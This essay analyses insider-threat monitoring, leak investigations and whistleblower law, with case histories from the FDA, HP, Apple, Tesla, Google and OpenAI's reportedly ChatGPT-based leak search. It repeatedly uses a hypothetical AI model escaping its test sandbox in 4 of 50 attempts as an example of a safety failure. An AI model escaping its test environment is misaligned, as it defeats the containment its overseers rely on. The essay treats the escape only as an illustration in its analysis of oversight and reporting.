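The 1% false alarm rate mainly determines the workload. Lowering it makes the alerts more accurate but doesn't stop the software from flagging whistleblowers. At 0.1%, the software would flag about 5 ordinary employees instead of 50, and more than half of the 19 people flagged in total would be preparing a report. A quick human check that clears people with a routine explanation has a similar effect, since neither a thief nor a whistleblower has one they can safely give.

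The example also assumes that the lab scores everyone once. If the software has an independent 1% chance of flagging each ordinary employee every week, it will flag about 41% of them at least once in a year. The lab would then either investigate a large part of its workforce or learn to close most alerts quickly.

A security chief could accept all of this and still want to investigate every alert, because the theft of a dangerous model might do more harm than ten unnecessary inquiries, especially if each inquiry is short and confidential. That argument is reasonable as long as an inquiry does the whistleblower little harm. It fails if investigators inform the manager who is the subject of the whistleblower's report, or if the company uses a minor policy breach found during the inquiry to dismiss the employee.

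### The FDA's surveillance of its own scientists

The best-documented inquiry that grew out of control took place at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States. In January 2009 a group of its scientists wrote to Barack Obama's transition team, alleging that managers had pressed them to approve devices against their scientific judgment. In March 2010 the New York Times reported their warnings about radiation from CT scans used to screen for colon cancer. General Electric, which had applied to market a scanner for that purpose, complained that someone had released confidential information from its application.

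The FDA had a legitimate reason to investigate, because federal law forbids the agency's staff to disclose companies' trade secrets. In April 2010 it installed commercial monitoring software on the laptop of one of the scientists, Robert Smith, and soon extended the monitoring to four of his colleagues. The software took a screenshot every few seconds, recorded keystrokes and copied files from personal USB sticks. It also captured messages in private e-mail accounts that the scientists opened at work, including messages to congressional staff, lawyers and journalists. Investigators could read complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers, while the scientists were still drafting them.

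The FDA asked the inspector general of its parent department to open a criminal investigation. In May 2010 the inspector general declined, finding no evidence of a crime and noting that the scientists could lawfully take safety concerns to Congress or the press. The monitoring continued, and Lichtblau and Shane reported in the New York Times in July 2012 that an inquiry into a possible leak by five people had grown into an effort to counter the agency's critics. The investigators listed 21 employees, congressional officials, researchers and journalists whom they believed to be working together.

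The extent of the surveillance became public partly because a contractor mistakenly posted about 80,000 pages of the collected material on an open website. By then, six current and former employees had sued, saying that the FDA had used their messages to harass them or force them out. The Office of Special Counsel had also found enough substance in the scientists' safety claims to call for a full investigation of those claims.

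In February 2014 the inspector general reported that the FDA's worry about a leak had been reasonable, but that the agency should first have worked out with its lawyers whether such intrusive monitoring was appropriate and how to keep it legal. A congressional staff report published the same month, *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA*, was harsher and criticised the lack of written rules to protect whistleblowers.

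If an AI lab installed similar software after a leak about a safety test, its most vocal safety researchers would probably be the obvious suspects.

### The memoranda of 2012 and 2018

On 20 June 2012 Carolyn Lerner, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, sent federal agencies a memorandum on monitoring staff communications. She accepted that agencies may lawfully do this for security and other purposes, but urged them to review their practices so that monitoring would not interfere with confidential reports to her office or to inspectors general, or discourage staff from making them. She also warned that an agency that deliberately targeted such a report, or even a draft of one, could be found to have retaliated. The White House budget office passed the memorandum on to agencies' chief information officers and lawyers.

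Her successor, Henry Kerner, issued an updated memorandum in February 2018 that largely repeated this advice. Both memoranda depend heavily on an agency's intent. They make it risky for an agency to monitor an employee for going to an inspector general, but they are less help when software scans everyone and happens to pick up a complaint. Neither gave agencies a technical standard for avoiding that, such as a list of addresses to exclude.

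### Whistleblower safeguards in federal insider threat policy

Federal insider threat programmes grew out of army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning's disclosures to WikiLeaks in 2010. Executive Order 13587, which Obama signed in October 2011, told agencies with classified networks to set up programmes to deter, detect and mitigate insider threats. A national policy and minimum standards followed in November 2012, and they required agencies to monitor what users do on those networks. The policy's definition of an insider threat includes the unauthorised disclosure of national security information.

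Activities under the order "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate disclosures" that whistleblower laws protect. A separate presidential directive, PPD-19 of October 2012, forbade agencies to punish intelligence employees for protected disclosures, including by taking away their security clearances, which they usually need to do their jobs.

An episode in 2014 showed how hard the safeguard is to apply. Senator Charles Grassley said that the head of the FBI's insider threat programme had told congressional staff not to worry about whistleblowers, because they had to register to be protected and the programme would then know to avoid them. A register would reveal to the security team the people who most need to stay hidden from it.

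In the other episode, routine counterintelligence monitoring at the CIA picked up e-mails in which congressional staff and the official who handled whistleblowing for the inspector general of the intelligence community discussed pending complaints. The inspector general notified Congress in March 2014 and said he was concerned about whistleblowers' confidentiality, but the public did not see his letters until 2018. The order's ban on *seeking* to detect whistleblowers did not prevent this, because the monitoring could collect such e-mails without anyone looking for whistleblowers.

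None of these rules binds a private AI lab. A lab could still copy the order's wording into its own policy, and the policy would protect whistleblowers better if it also covered reports that the software collects by accident.

### The argument for exempting reporting channels

With an exemption, the monitoring software would ignore certain activity, such as visits to the hotline's website and messages to a regulator's reporting address.

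1. Some dangers at a lab will come to light only if an employee reports them.
2. Many employees will not report if they expect the company to identify them.
3. The lab's ordinary monitoring can identify them.
4. The exemption would cost less in security than it would gain in reports.

If all four claims hold, a lab should exempt its reporting channels. The first follows from how much employees see that outsiders cannot. The second depends on how people behave and will be truer of some workplaces than others. The third follows from what the software records, and the CIA episode illustrates it. Security teams mostly dispute the fourth.

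One objection to exempting whistleblowing channels from monitoring is that a thief would use the exemption. The lab would have to tell every employee which channels its software ignores. An engineer could then send stolen files through one of them, labelled as evidence for a regulator. An engineer who expected to be caught could also file a complaint first and then call the investigation retaliation.

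This is a serious problem for an exemption based on who the employee is or how a file is labeled, but a much smaller one for an exemption based on where the material is sent. Sending training code to a regulator's official address does not get it to a competitor. The lab should therefore exempt only a short list of verified addresses. Filing a complaint as cover would not help a thief much either, because the exemption would hide only the complaint. The lab would still have records of what the engineer copied and where else it went.

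An anonymous hotline could still be used to steal files. Many hotlines give reporters a case number so they can return to the conversation. If the site also lets them download earlier attachments, a thief could upload a file at work and download it at home. The operator can prevent this by not letting reporters download attachments. A file size limit would keep out model weights, but not a one-page description of a valuable training method.

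Labs that find a complete exemption too risky could have the software send any alert that involves a reporting channel straight to an outside lawyer or an ombudsperson, without showing it to the security analysts. The reviewer would refer the case to the analysts only if there were signs of theft apart from the report. This keeps some protection against thieves, and it also covers reports that the software collects by accident. Its weakness is that the lab chooses and pays the reviewer, so employees have to trust someone whose independence they cannot easily check.

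Logging the time, destination and size of employees' messages without recording their text gives whistleblowers only limited protection. A log entry showing that one researcher spent 40 minutes on the hotline's website on Tuesday is enough to identify the author of a complaint that arrived on Wednesday. To protect whistleblowers better, the lab would have to remove names from the entries or restrict access to them until a separate reviewer approved it.

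When another company hosts a lab's hotline, the lab's administrators cannot search the hotline's records. Some labs' anonymous hotlines already work this way. But if an employee opens the site on a work laptop, the lab's monitoring may still record the visit. Outside hosting works best when the lab also exempts the site from its logs and tells staff plainly that they can use a personal phone.

If the exemption covers only verified destinations and these precautions are in place, the fourth premise seems likely to hold for messages, but it is harder to defend for documents. The researcher who copied the evaluation report would still have set off an alert by moving a confidential file to a laptop, before any exempt address was involved. A lab can't ignore all such copying, because it would then miss theft as well.

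The researcher could avoid copying the report by giving the regulator its title, date and version number, so that the regulator can demand it from the lab. This works only if the regulator has the power to demand documents and the lab stores old versions where the managers concerned cannot delete them.

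## How leak investigations work, and the technology industry's record

In the case of the copied evaluation report, software detected a file leaving the lab and an analyst then asked why. A leak investigation usually starts later, after confidential information has appeared outside the company, typically in a news story. Suppose a news site reports that a lab's unreleased model escaped its sandbox in 4 of 50 attempts. The lab knows what information leaked, but any of its 5,000 employees could have been the source.

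### Matching the story to a document

Investigators first search for internal documents that contain the published details. Small peculiarities help most. If the published story says 4 of 50, and Monday's draft gave that figure but Thursday's final version corrected it to 5, the information probably came from the draft. A misspelt project name or an outdated chart can help identify the source document in the same way.

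A match between published details and an internal document can establish which version the information came from. The evidence is much weaker if the same figure also appeared on a slide, in a chat channel and in a talk to forty people. A match also can't show that the source ever had the document, since a colleague may have read the number aloud. Reporters who want to protect a source will paraphrase and combine several accounts, which makes matching harder. The draft's author is the person most likely to be falsely suspected at this stage, because they opened it more often than anyone else.

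### Listing who had access

The investigators then use the logs to list everyone who could have seen the document. Suppose 60 people had permission to open the draft and 22 of them did so before the story appeared. If one of the 22 was the source and the investigators knew nothing else, each would have a 1 in 22 chance of being the leaker, or about 4.5%. If there is also a 30% chance that the information got out some other way, the figure falls to 0.7 / 22, or about 3.2%. In either case, at least 21 of the 22 people who opened the draft did not leak it.

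Investigators need other evidence to single out one person, and they often look for contact with the press. If one employee in ten has been in touch with a reporter who covers AI, about two of the 21 innocent readers will have been too. Even if the leaker certainly had such contact, that still leaves about three suspects.

Investigators relied heavily on this kind of clue in a well-known government case. In 2017 the news site The Intercept showed American officials a copy of a secret intelligence report to authenticate it. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. Six people had printed the report, and only one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had e-mailed The Intercept from a work computer. Winner confessed, and a court sentenced her to 63 months in prison. But she had sent the report by post, and her e-mails were apparently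 about a podcast transcript, so an innocent podcast listener who had printed the report and sent similar e-mails would have looked just as guilty.

Tenting has the side effect of making access lists stronger evidence, because fewer people are on them. If only three people have seen a leaked document, investigators might start by giving each a one in three chance of being the leaker, and an innocent person may find it hard to prove otherwise.

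Employees can also keep access after they stop needing it. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, was one of the three employees the company dismissed in the autumn of 2026. She said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's e-mail. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Wang said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

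### Comparing marked copies

A company that expects a leak can give each recipient a slightly different copy. The copies may differ in wording, spacing or faint patterns in an image. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending everyone what looked like the same e-mail, with either one or two spaces after each sentence. Each gap gives two possibilities, so thirteen gaps allow 2¹³, or 8,192, different copies, enough for a lab with 5,000 staff.

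If the marked text appears in public, the company has strong evidence about which copy it came from but still doesn't know who released that copy. The recipient may have forwarded it to a colleague, left it on a printer or opened it on a train. The marks often don't survive. Web pages normally display two spaces as one, and a reporter who paraphrases the e-mail removes the marks.

One advantage of marked copies for employees is that the company can use them without reading anyone's messages. But they only work for documents the company marked before the leak, so investigators usually have to rely on weaker evidence.

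### Interviewing people and examining devices

Investigators tend to interview people once they have a short list of suspects. A confession is valuable if it includes details that only the source would know, such as when a file was sent and to which address. A nervous or inconsistent answer proves very little, because someone who didn't leak may look guilty after lying about something else, such as applying for other jobs or once having lunch with a journalist.

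In the United States, a company lawyer who conducts these interviews normally begins by warning the employee that the lawyer represents the company, not the employee. The company can later give prosecutors what the employee said or use it in court. An employee who refuses to answer risks dismissal.

Examining a device can produce the best evidence, such as a message to the reporter with the draft attached. It can also show that someone copied the draft to a USB stick an hour before the story appeared, which is suspicious but could have an innocent explanation. Finding nothing does not clear anyone, because a person can photograph a screen with their own phone and leave no trace on the laptop. Deleted messages are ambiguous too, because many people set their chat apps to erase messages automatically. A safety researcher who has been talking to a lawyer has a particularly good reason to do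 so.

Searching a device also reveals a lot that has nothing to do with the leak. Investigators looking for the source of the sandbox story might find that one of the 22 readers had e-mailed an unrelated file home to print it.

### Deciding what happened

A private company can punish a suspected leaker on weaker evidence than a criminal court would need to convict. The less certainty its managers require, the more innocent people they will punish. If a lab dismissed everyone it judged 70% likely to be a source, and its judgments were accurate on average, about three in ten of those dismissed would be innocent. A lab might tolerate that error rate after a theft of model weights, but it is too high for a response to an embarrassing article.

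Managers who cannot prove that an employee leaked may be tempted to dismiss that person for a smaller breach instead, such as e-mailing a file home. The dismissal is then based on something the employee did, but the company still has not established who spoke to the reporter. Colleagues will probably form their own views about why the employee was dismissed.

Investigators would make better decisions if they wrote down how else the information might have got out and what evidence counts against each possibility. Someone outside the management line criticised in the story could then review their reasoning. Many leak investigations, if conducted honestly, will end without identifying the source.

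### OpenAI's ChatGPT-based search

OpenAI was advertising for an insider-risk investigator by early 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The duties were ordinary for such a post: developing warning indicators, conducting discreet investigations with the legal and personnel departments, training staff and helping install data-loss prevention controls. Candidates needed at least three years of cybersecurity experience and knowledge of the tools that gather logs and score users' behaviour.

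In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's security team uses a special version of ChatGPT to investigate leaks. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the team reportedly gives the text to this system, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and e-mail. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the system looks for files or channels that contain the published information, shows who had access to them and suggests possible sources. The Decoder says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and speculates that the system may be based on an internal data-analysis agent that OpenAI engineers had recently presented.

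If the report is right, the system automates the work of matching leaked material to internal sources and listing who had access, and its results have the same limits as when people do that work. It could find a leaked figure in nine places where investigators would have found two, which would make the list of suspects longer and more accurate. But a language model can produce a plausible suggestion from weak evidence, and a ranked list of names may look more conclusive than it is, so investigators should treat it as a list of places to look.

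This kind of search is a particular problem for safety staff. If a story is about a failed safety test, the channels most likely to match it are those where researchers discussed the failure and argued about what to do. The people who objected most openly would have both access and an apparent motive, and the search might miss a source who had kept quiet.

The arrest of an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder in October 2026 does not show that the search works. *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026) credits the company's models with identifying the engineer, but in the statement it quotes, OpenAI says only that the models helped it understand the device and where it came from. *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026) likewise reports that OpenAI asked its models to work out what the device was. Most of the evidence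 against the engineer came from older methods. *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that prosecutors cite camera footage of him near a room he had no authority to enter. The case also does not involve a leak to the press.

### Hewlett-Packard's investigation of its own board

In January 2006 the technology news site CNET published details of a private strategy meeting of Hewlett-Packard's (HP) directors. The board had suffered earlier leaks, and its chairwoman, Patricia Dunn, wanted to know who was responsible. HP's lawyers and security staff worked with outside investigators, who obtained call records by phoning telephone companies and pretending to be the people they were investigating, a practice known as pretexting. The targets included seven current or former directors, nine journalists and two employees. Posing as a disgruntled HP insider,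 the investigators also sent a CNET reporter an e-mail with tracking software attached, hoping she would forward it to her source.

The investigators correctly identified the source of the leak. When Dunn presented their results to the board in May 2006, the director George Keyworth acknowledged that he had spoken to CNET. Another director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest at the investigators' methods. The investigation became public in September, and Keyworth and Dunn both left the board that month.

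California brought felony charges against Dunn, three outside investigators, and an HP lawyer who was also the company's director of ethics. A judge dismissed the charges against Dunn in March 2007, and the lawyer and two of the investigators avoided convictions in the state case by doing community service. The third investigator pleaded guilty to federal charges and in 2012 received a three-month prison sentence. HP paid $14.5 million to settle the state's civil case. Congress meanwhile made it a federal crime to obtain phone records by deception.

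Keyworth's disclosure damaged HP far less than the search for him did. HP had also put its director of ethics in charge of the inquiry, so the person who should have objected to the methods was responsible for getting a result.

### Apple's 29 leakers

Apple told its staff in a 2018 memo that it had caught 29 leakers the year before and that 12 of them had been arrested. The 29 included employees, contractors and people who worked for suppliers. Bloomberg obtained the memo and published it that April.

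Apple described several of its leak cases. It fired an employee who told a reporter about a meeting on the company's software plans and who said he had not expected to be caught. Another employee leaked an unreleased version of the iPhone's operating system, and Apple identified him within days. Computer forensics helped catch several people who passed product details to a blogger.

These figures show that a determined company can identify many of its leakers, or at least people it is confident were leakers. Apple did not say in the memo how many leaks it had failed to trace or how many people it had wrongly suspected, so its success rate can't be calculated. It also did not say what happened to those arrested. Apple wrote the memo to discourage staff from leaking, which gave it good reason to present its successes.

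### Tesla and Martin Tripp

Martin Tripp was a technician at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada. In June 2018 Business Insider reported, based partly on internal documents, that Tesla was wasting a large amount of material as it built its Model 3 cars. Tesla questioned, dismissed and sued Tripp, accusing him of hacking its manufacturing system and sending data to outsiders. It later claimed $167 million in damages.

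Tripp admitted giving information to the reporter but denied hacking. He said he wanted to expose waste and the use of punctured battery cells in cars, and he took his concerns to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Tesla denied putting damaged cells in cars. On the day the lawsuit became public, the company told the local sheriff that it had received a call warning that Tripp planned to attack the factory. Deputies found him unarmed and concluded there was no credible threat.

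In 2019 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Sean Gouthro, a former security manager at the factory, had told the SEC that Tesla's investigators hacked into Tripp's phone and had him followed. Tesla said the allegations were untrue. In 2020 a federal judge threw out Tripp's counterclaim for defamation, and he agreed to pay Tesla $400,000 to end the case.

The settlement did not resolve whether the battery cells were dangerous. Someone can break confidentiality rules and still be right about a hazard, and a leak investigation covers only the breach.

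### Google's confidentiality rules and the 2019 dismissals

Google's case began when the company fired an employee at Nest, its smart-home device maker, for Facebook posts complaining about managers. Albergotti (2023), in *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism*, reports that Google cited its data classification guidelines, which barred staff from disclosing confidential information. The employee complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects the right to discuss working conditions, and eventually got the job back.

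The lawsuit that followed in 2016, *Doe v. Google*, challenged the rules themselves. The complaint described an internal programme, Stopleaks, through which Google encouraged employees to report colleagues they suspected of leaking. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Pays California, Workers Largest PAGA-Only Settlement* (2023), the plaintiffs said Google and a staffing agency barred them from discussing pay, reporting safety problems and writing novels. They sued under a California law that lets employees enforce the labour code on the state's behalf. A trial court held that federal labour law blocked the claims, but an appeals court revived them.

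Google revised the guidelines in 2017 and settled without admitting wrongdoing. A judge approved the $27 million deal in December 2023. After lawyers' fees and other costs, about $17.7 million remained. The state took three quarters of that, and 96,939 employees shared the rest, roughly $46 each. Google's revenue that year was more than $300 billion, so the revised rules and the notice to staff about their rights probably mattered more than the money.

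The labour board heard a separate dispute over dismissals Google made in late 2019. That November, Google dismissed four engineers for what it called breaches of its data security policies, as Silicon UK reported. Three of them had organised colleagues against Google's work with the US border agency. The fourth, Laurence Berland, had opposed the company's use of consultants known for resisting unions, and Google objected that he had looked at colleagues' calendars. In December it dismissed a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, who had built a browser pop-up that told colleagues of their right to organise. Google drew part of its accusation from access logs, and none of these cases depended on proof that someone had leaked a particular document to the press.

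A trial opened in August 2021. Berland settled privately, and the remaining cases ended in March 2022 in a deal covering six people. Style Magazine's *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* reports that the terms were secret and that Google had denied retaliating. Before the deal, the judge had ordered Google to hand over more than 1,500 documents that it had tried to withhold as privileged, according to Masmoudi (2022). One of the dismissed engineers told Vice that the documents were mostly about business and anti-union strategy and showed that Google was closely watching individual organisers. Because the case settled, no judge ruled on whether the security breaches were the real reason for the dismissals.

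According to Michael Duff, a law professor and former labour board attorney cited in Fortune (2021), the board can order a company to reinstate a worker with back pay but cannot impose punitive damages, and appeals can last for years. A company willing to wait can therefore make even a strong complaint expensive to pursue.

### Which lessons carry over to AI labs

HP's experience applies almost completely to AI labs. A lab can correctly identify a leaker and still harm itself more than the leak did. Posing as a reporter's source would be as foolish for a lab as it was for HP. A lab should decide before the next leak which methods it will never use, and it should hold its contractors to the same limits.

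The Tripp case suggests that a lab should investigate the source of a leak separately from the leak's claims. If a leaked document describes a dangerous model, one team can look for the source while another, which doesn't need to know the source's name, checks whether the danger is real. Otherwise the lab may spend weeks looking for the leaker without examining the model.

Apple's approach suits AI labs less well. Its secrets mostly concerned products it was about to announce, so keeping them did the public very little harm. The same is true of many secrets leaked from AI companies. Meta, for example, dismissed about 20 people in 2025 after reports about internal meetings and unannounced products. But a failed safety test may never become public unless someone discloses it, and a lab that boasts about catching leakers will discourage people from disclosing such tests as well as from gossiping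 about launch dates.

Thousands of people in factories and offices may handle a new phone, and their opinions of it do little to identify who leaked its design. At an AI lab, only a few dozen people may know about a failed safety test, and those who objected to it are the most obvious suspects. Investigators there should give motive much less weight than they would in a product leak, because an internal complaint is weak evidence of leaking, and treating it as a clue punishes people for using the channel the company asked them to use.

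Cost used to limit leak investigations. HP had to hire detectives, and Apple needed forensic specialists. A system like the one OpenAI reportedly uses could search the whole company's messages after every article, however trivial. Labs therefore need a written rule to limit searches, since cost no longer does much to limit them.

Some AI secrets, though, are far more dangerous than an early picture of a phone. If someone has copied model weights, a lab has good reason to examine devices quickly and to accept a higher risk of troubling innocent employees. The intrusiveness of the search should depend on the harm the leaked material could do. For the story about 4 escapes in 50 attempts, the lab could reasonably match the text and check the access logs, then stop if neither gave a clear answer. If the instructions for reproducing the escapes had also leaked, the lab would have a much better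 case for going further.

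## Leaks and protected disclosures in whistleblower law

If the lab finds the employee who told a reporter about the 4 escapes in 50 attempts, its right to punish them depends on whether the leak was also a protected disclosure under whistleblower law.

### The elements of a protected disclosure

Whistleblower laws differ widely, but under nearly all of them, protection depends on who makes the report, what it is about, who receives it, what the person reporting believes and what means they use. A report usually has to meet all five requirements, so an employee with an excellent case on four can still lose.

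Whistleblower laws normally protect employees, though some also cover other people. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 extends to contractors, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. In the United States, protection often depends on the employer. One statute covers federal employees and another covers staff of publicly traded companies, but an engineer at a private start-up may fall under neither.

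Most American statutes protect only disclosures about breaches of the law, and often only breaches of particular laws. A few laws, including those of New York and the United Kingdom, also protect disclosures about dangers to people, even if no one has broken the law.

Who received the information matters most in disputes about leaks. Legislators have generally protected reports to people who can correct the problem, such as managers and regulators, but have been much more cautious about protecting disclosures to journalists.

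The employee's belief must be genuine and reasonable for someone with the same training and information, but it need not be correct. The researcher's report stays protected even if a later check shows that two of the four escapes were logging errors. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the English Court of Appeal held that a lecturer could claim protection for reporting what he believed was a crime, even though the conduct was not yet an offence. The EU directive disregards the employee's motive, and a British tribunal can cut compensation by up to a quarter for bad faith but cannot refuse protection on that ground.

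To be protected, a disclosure must usually be made lawfully. British law, for example, excludes a disclosure if making it is a crime. Even when the law protects a report, it may not protect the copying of documents behind it.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. The act forbids publicly traded companies from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, or another federal offence involving fraud against shareholders. The report must go to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or someone else in the company with authority to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

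The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous to those it covers, who can sue directly in federal court and recover double their lost pay. The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The act covers violations of securities law by private companies too, since a company can defraud investors without listing its shares.

But Dodd-Frank is stricter about who must receive the report. It defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation "to the Commission", according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president of the property company Digital Realty Trust, was fired after reporting possible securities violations only to senior management. He had not used the complaint procedure in Sarbanes-Oxley, so he sued under Dodd-Frank, according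 to MTSU's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. In February 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, rejecting a broader reading that would have covered people who report only inside the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018).

Under the ruling, an employee who writes to the SEC on Monday and tells a manager on Tuesday has Dodd-Frank protection for both reports, even if the manager never learns of the first, but an employee who tells only the manager has none. The common advice to raise concerns internally first therefore leaves employees without Dodd-Frank's stronger remedy until they also write to the SEC.

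### California and New York

State law covers many more subjects. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code bars employers, publicly traded or not, from adopting rules that prevent employees from reporting violations of state or federal statutes, or of local, state or federal regulations. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation. Employees may report to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem, and may testify to a public body holding an inquiry. Another provision forbids retaliation.

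In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a report counts as a protected disclosure even if the recipient already knows about the violation. A lab therefore cannot defeat a claim by showing that a manager had read the test results before a researcher complained about them.

The trade secret exception is a bigger obstacle. As printed in the 2024 California Code, the section does not apply to employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of "trade secret information". A lab could argue that the whole evaluation report is a trade secret because competitors would like to know where its model is weak. The argument is strong for the appendix, which describes the lab's tools and methods, but weaker for the bare fact that the lab broke a law. If courts accepted the argument for that fact, companies could treat most evidence of wrongdoing as a trade secret.

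New York's law, which the state broadened in 2022, protects employees who report a practice they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They can report it to a supervisor or a public body, a term that includes elected local councils. Before going to a public body, they must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer, except in cases such as imminent danger. An AI researcher's rights may therefore depend on whether they work in a company's San Francisco or New York office.

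### When a lab lists its shares

The whistleblower provision of Sarbanes-Oxley covers the American staff of Google and Meta, whose shares trade publicly, but generally not the staff of private labs. In 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, the document a company must give the SEC before selling shares to the public. The provision applies to a company in this position only once the registration takes effect, usually around the first day of trading.

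Employees can also compare the filing's many public statements with what they see at work. It contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning of "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Such warnings make it harder for an employee to argue that the company hid the general danger from investors.

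Specific facts are different. In a 2021 case about a privacy flaw in Google's social network, a federal appeals court held that investors could sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing such problems as a future possibility when it had already found one. Similarly, if a lab's prospectus warned that its models could escape a test environment when an internal report showed that one already had, an employee who reported the discrepancy would have a plausible claim to protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. They could also write to the SEC, and Dodd-Frank might protect them even before the shares started trading.

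This protection still depends on harm to investors. A failed test that reveals a possible danger to the public but would hardly affect the share price does not fit well under a law about fraud. The lab may also have described its testing so vaguely that no result could make the description false. A stock market listing gives staff a valuable new way to expose false statements, but not a general right to report dangers.

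### Section 7 and working conditions

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, the main US labour relations statute, gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. It does not mention whistleblowing, but it lets employees take their complaint to colleagues, a government agency or the press, even if they do not believe that their employer broke a law. The act excludes supervisors, who include many team leaders at AI labs.

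Section 7 generally does not protect an employee who acts purely alone, but it usually protects someone who speaks for a group or tries to organise one. The complaint must also concern the employees' own interests as workers. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the labour board denied protection to two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because their concern was for the residents.

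Five researchers who tell a reporter that their lab makes them work 80-hour weeks would have a strong claim to protection under section 7. If they add that exhausted staff are skipping safety tests, section 7 probably protects that remark too, because it is connected to working conditions. It probably doesn't protect a statement that the model is unsafe for the public if the statement doesn't mention their work.

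Employees can also lose the protection through disloyalty. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets attacking the quality of the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. On this reasoning, researchers who publicly criticise a lab's product should say how the criticism relates to their jobs.

### The Boeing auditors and the air marshal

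Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann joined Boeing in January 2007 to audit the computer controls behind its financial reporting. They came to believe that managers were pressing auditors to rate those controls as effective, and they complained internally several times. After a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* contacted them, Neumann described the pressure to her, and Tides later sent her internal documents and e-mails from his work computer. The newspaper published its story on 17 July.

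Boeing already suspected a leak and was monitoring both auditors' work computers and e-mail accounts. They admitted talking to the reporter, and the company fired them. They argued that Sarbanes-Oxley covered them because it protects employees who "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a regulator, and officials could get the information from a newspaper. In *Tides v. The Boeing Co* (Silverman, 2011), the federal appeals court whose territory includes California rejected this argument because it would protect disclosures to almost anyone who might pass the information on to an official. The statute lists three kinds of recipient, and the press is not among them. The court did not decide whether a neighbouring clause of the act might cover the press, because the auditors had not relied on it.

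Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, also went to a reporter, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). According to the ruling, his agency briefed its marshals in July 2003 on a plot to hijack long-distance flights. A few days later it cancelled all overnight missions from Las Vegas. A supervisor told MacLean that the aim was to save money on hotels, and an official in the inspector general's office said nothing could be done. MacLean then told a reporter for the news channel MSNBC. Members of Congress objected to the cancellations, and the agency reversed them within 24 hours of the story.

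The agency learned he was the source only after he gave a television interview in disguise the following year and colleagues recognised his voice. It fired him in 2006 for disclosing sensitive security information.

The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, protects "any disclosure" of certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger unless a law specifically prohibits it. The agency's regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that a regulation is not a "law" in this sense, partly because an agency could otherwise escape the act by writing a rule against whistleblowing. The government had warned that the decision would let each of the agency's 60,000 employees decide whether to keep security information secret. The Court called such concerns legitimate but left them to Congress and the president.

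All three men had first raised their concerns internally. Their cases ended differently because two statutes were worded differently, and staff at a private AI lab are in the auditors' position. If a scientist at a federal testing centre and a colleague at the lab read the same evaluation report, the federal scientist could have a right to tell a reporter about it that the lab employee lacks. Even the federal scientist might have to withhold the appendix, because the ban on disclosing companies' trade secrets that applied to the FDA's scientists is a statute, not a regulation.

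The case for excluding the press is reasonable. A reporter cannot order anyone to fix anything, and nobody can take back a published story. The story about the air marshals also revealed to potential hijackers which flights had lost their guards. But the exclusion works well only if the officials on the approved list do their jobs. MacLean's supervisor and the inspector general's office had the facts and did nothing, and it took publicity to change the decision.

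### Going public in the EU and the UK

European law does not exclude the press, but it attaches conditions. The EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, consumer protection, data protection and network security. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules. A reporter of such a breach may choose between an internal channel and a public authority. To go public, they must meet one of these conditions:

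- they reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time, which normally means three months, or six in justified cases;
- they reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
- they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or would probably fail, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

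Under the danger condition, an employee who reasonably thinks a model is about to cause irreversible damage does not have to wait three months. A company will answer that AI researchers disagree widely about which dangers are imminent, so the outcome may depend on how specific the evidence is.

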